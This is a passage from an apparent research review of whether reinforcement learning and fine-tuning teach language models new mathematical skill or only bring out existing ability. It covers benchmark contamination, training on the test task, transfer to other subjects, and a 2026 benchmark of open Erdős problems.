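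They are probably right that memory explains a large part of it, but the experiment doesn't rule out the other explanation. Long arithmetic is a different task from competition mathematics, and the reward was different too. Writing code might help a model set up a geometry problem but help little with a long sum that it has to calculate itself. Shao and colleagues also report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B stayed accurate when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, which a model that only remembered answers couldn't do. But it stopped writing code when they reworded the story. It may have memorised worked solutions in code and learned to reuse them with new numbers, which would make both explanations partly right.

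*Probe with Participation Trophies* offers some evidence that random rewards can do more than help a model recall memorized test problems. It reports training an OLMo-2 checkpoint with random rewards on prompts of random tokens, which can't trigger recall of any particular problem. The results differed sharply depending on whether the prompt also told the model to solve a mathematics problem and show its reasoning. The instruction seems to have been enough to bring out useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

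AIME 2025 is the fairest of the public tests here because its problems are newer than all these models' training data. Shao and colleagues found that correct rewards had a clear advantage on it, while the other rewards changed scores by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. On the 2024 contest, three of those other rewards had each added about ten points. Whether the reward depended on the right answer mattered a lot when the model couldn't have seen the problems.

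### Which earlier results this weakens

Much of the evidence for elicitation comes from testing Qwen2.5 models on MATH500. Training on one problem doubled the MATH500 score of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had the same pre-training data as the contaminated Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Power sampling recovered most of reinforcement learning's MATH500 gain on the 7B model. Because power sampling favours a model's most likely solutions, it also favours memorised ones, so some of that recovery may be recall. Contamination also inflates the gain from correct rewards, so it doesn't strengthen the case for teaching.

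The pass@k comparison by Yue and colleagues holds up better. Their base models overtook the trained ones on Minerva as well as on MATH500, and the 7B Qwen models could complete the text of almost none of the Minerva problems. Qwen2.5-7B completed the text of 4 of the 30 AIME 2024 problems, but it had solved 23. The completion test can miss problems that a model saw in different wording, so this doesn't prove that the rest were new to it. But memorization is unlikely to be the main reason that base models catch up when they get many attempts.

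### Practice on the test task

Practising the same kind of question can also give a model an advantage on a benchmark whose problems it has never seen. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, distinguish this from contamination and consider it legitimate, or at least unavoidable. For example, developers may include question-and-answer data in pre-training, or choose the pre-training mix that does best on benchmarks.

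They compared 56 base models, with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, on GSM8K and on MMLU, the multiple-choice knowledge test. To separate the effect of a model's age from its size and amount of data, they fitted the accuracy $A$ to

$$A = \alpha \max(0,\ \log C - c_e) + \theta N + r$$

$C$ is pre-training compute, $r$ is the score from random guessing, and $c_e$ is the point at which models start to score above $r$. $N$ is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so $\theta$ is the advantage of newer models at equal compute. This advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

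Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, using about 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K and about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU. Afterwards, the difference between newer and older models was small and no longer statistically significant. The older models had gained far more, often rising more than ten points from chance level.

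The researchers also created the gap deliberately. They fine-tuned one copy of each of the larger old models on the practice data and left another copy alone, which produced differences like those between new and old models. When they gave both copies further practice, the differences disappeared. Memorised test questions are unlikely to explain the gap, because newer models had no visible advantage on two other benchmarks until the researchers rewrote these as MMLU-style multiple choice.

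The same problem affects any comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning. In a made-up example, a base model scores 30% on a benchmark and its fine-tuned version scores 60%. After both train on the same 10,000 practice questions like those in the test, they score 58% and 62%. The base model could therefore make up most of the 30-point gap with modest practice, and only 4 points remain as a lasting advantage of the original fine-tuning. Comparing the models without this extra practice would make the difference in ability look much larger.

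Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that the gap between two models before fine-tuning is a poor guide to the gap after it. The older models may have had the ability all along, or they may have learned in fine-tuning what the newer ones had learned in pre-training. Ten examples can show a model what a question looks like, but 600,000 worked examples might teach it a good deal of mathematics, so it is hard to choose how many to allow, as it is with the sampling budget in the pass@k experiments. To tell whether fine-tuning elicited the ability or taught it, one would need to repeat the experiment with much smaller amounts of data and see how quickly the gap closes.

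### Does mathematics training help with other subjects?

New mathematics problems test whether a model can apply what it learned within the subject. Researchers also check whether training on one subject improves results in another (transfer) or worsens them (forgetting).

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan et al., 2025) tested more than 20 open reasoning models on mathematics, science questions, planning, coding and instruction following. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other subjects. Because those models differed in many ways, Huan and colleagues also ran a controlled comparison, training versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics alone, some with SFT and some with reinforcement learning. The versions trained with reinforcement learning did well in other subjects, while the SFT versions often lost general abilities.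 SFT also changed the model's internal representations and word choices much more than reinforcement learning did.

This seems to favour reinforcement learning, but the two methods also used different training data. SFT used solutions written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, while reinforcement learning used the model's own attempts. Training on another model's solutions may disrupt a model more than training on its own, whatever the loss function. Cheng and colleagues cite later work by Chen and colleagues (2026), which found that training on the model's own output is a major reason models forget less with reinforcement learning.

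Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model with the same reinforcement learning on mathematics, and on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. Adding coding problems to Qwen's training helped with coding but not with every other task. SFT on Qwen3-32B's solutions made Gemma worse at every kind of task they tested outside mathematics. Qwen forgot less after SFT, and it scored higher on GPQA's science questions than the models trained with reinforcement learning.

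Their theory of strategy choice suggests why SFT is riskier. Reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that works on the training problems and keeps the base model's preferences among them, while SFT strengthens only the strategies the teacher demonstrated. SFT therefore makes the student less likely to try a strategy the teacher never used, even if a new task needs it. A teacher from the student's own model family probably favors similar strategies, which would explain why Qwen lost less than Gemma.

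Transfer is good evidence that a model hasn't just memorised answers, because remembering a contest problem won't help it plan a journey. It is weaker evidence that post-training taught a new skill, because the model may only have become better at using what it already knew, as when training on one mathematics problem raised chemistry scores. A lack of transfer to distant subjects doesn't show that the model learned nothing, just as a student can learn calculus without getting better at French. New problems that need the same mathematics in an unfamiliar form are a fairer test than a different subject.

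### Problems no one had solved

The surest way to rule out memorised answers is to test models on unsolved problems. In May 2026, an OpenAI model found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which the mathematician Paul Erdős posed in 1946 (Quanta Magazine, *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*). Announcements like this omit how many other problems the model failed on, what the attempts cost and how much people helped.

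Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, set up a more systematic test for the research institute Epoch AI. Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and that he considered difficult and important. The model has to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a programming language for proofs. A program checks the result, so a lucky guess can't count as a solution, unlike on AIME. Each model gets one attempt per problem, with no human help, a time limit of 72 hours and up to $300 of computing.

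GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, solved two of the 68 problems, and four other models from OpenAI and Anthropic solved none. According to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), Astra solved those two in all ten of its attempts at them, some of which were outside the official test. With larger budgets it solved three more, but not on every attempt, and the whole effort cost over $220,000. The benchmark's results page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of the problems as solved by 29 October 2026, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs from OpenAI. The training data for every model Epoch had tested by then ended before the earliest of these solutions.

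Astra can't have copied those proofs, so its mathematical ability extends beyond the benchmarks it trained for. The proofs may still consist mostly of known ideas. Adamczewski and Bloom warn that a small change to an existing method, one that everyone had missed, may solve even a famous problem, and that experts can take some time to recognize when this has happened. But combining known methods can be a skill of its own, as the experiments with invented functions suggest.

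These results don't show which stage of training gave Astra the ability. It could have learned the methods in pre-training, and post-training could have made it reliable enough to finish a long proof. Or reinforcement learning could have taught it how to search for a proof. To find out, someone would have to test Astra's base model on the same problems, with the same tools and a good prompt. At the limit of $300 per attempt, a thousand attempts at one problem could cost $300,000.

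A cheaper experiment would use versions of the model that the developer saved after each stage of training. Ten attempts at each of the two problems that Astra solves every time would cost at most $6,000 per version. If the version saved just before reinforcement learning already solved them in most attempts, little of Astra's success on them could be attributed to reinforcement learning. If that version failed all 20 attempts, reinforcement learning would at least have made the solutions reliable, and the developer would know where to use the thousand attempts.
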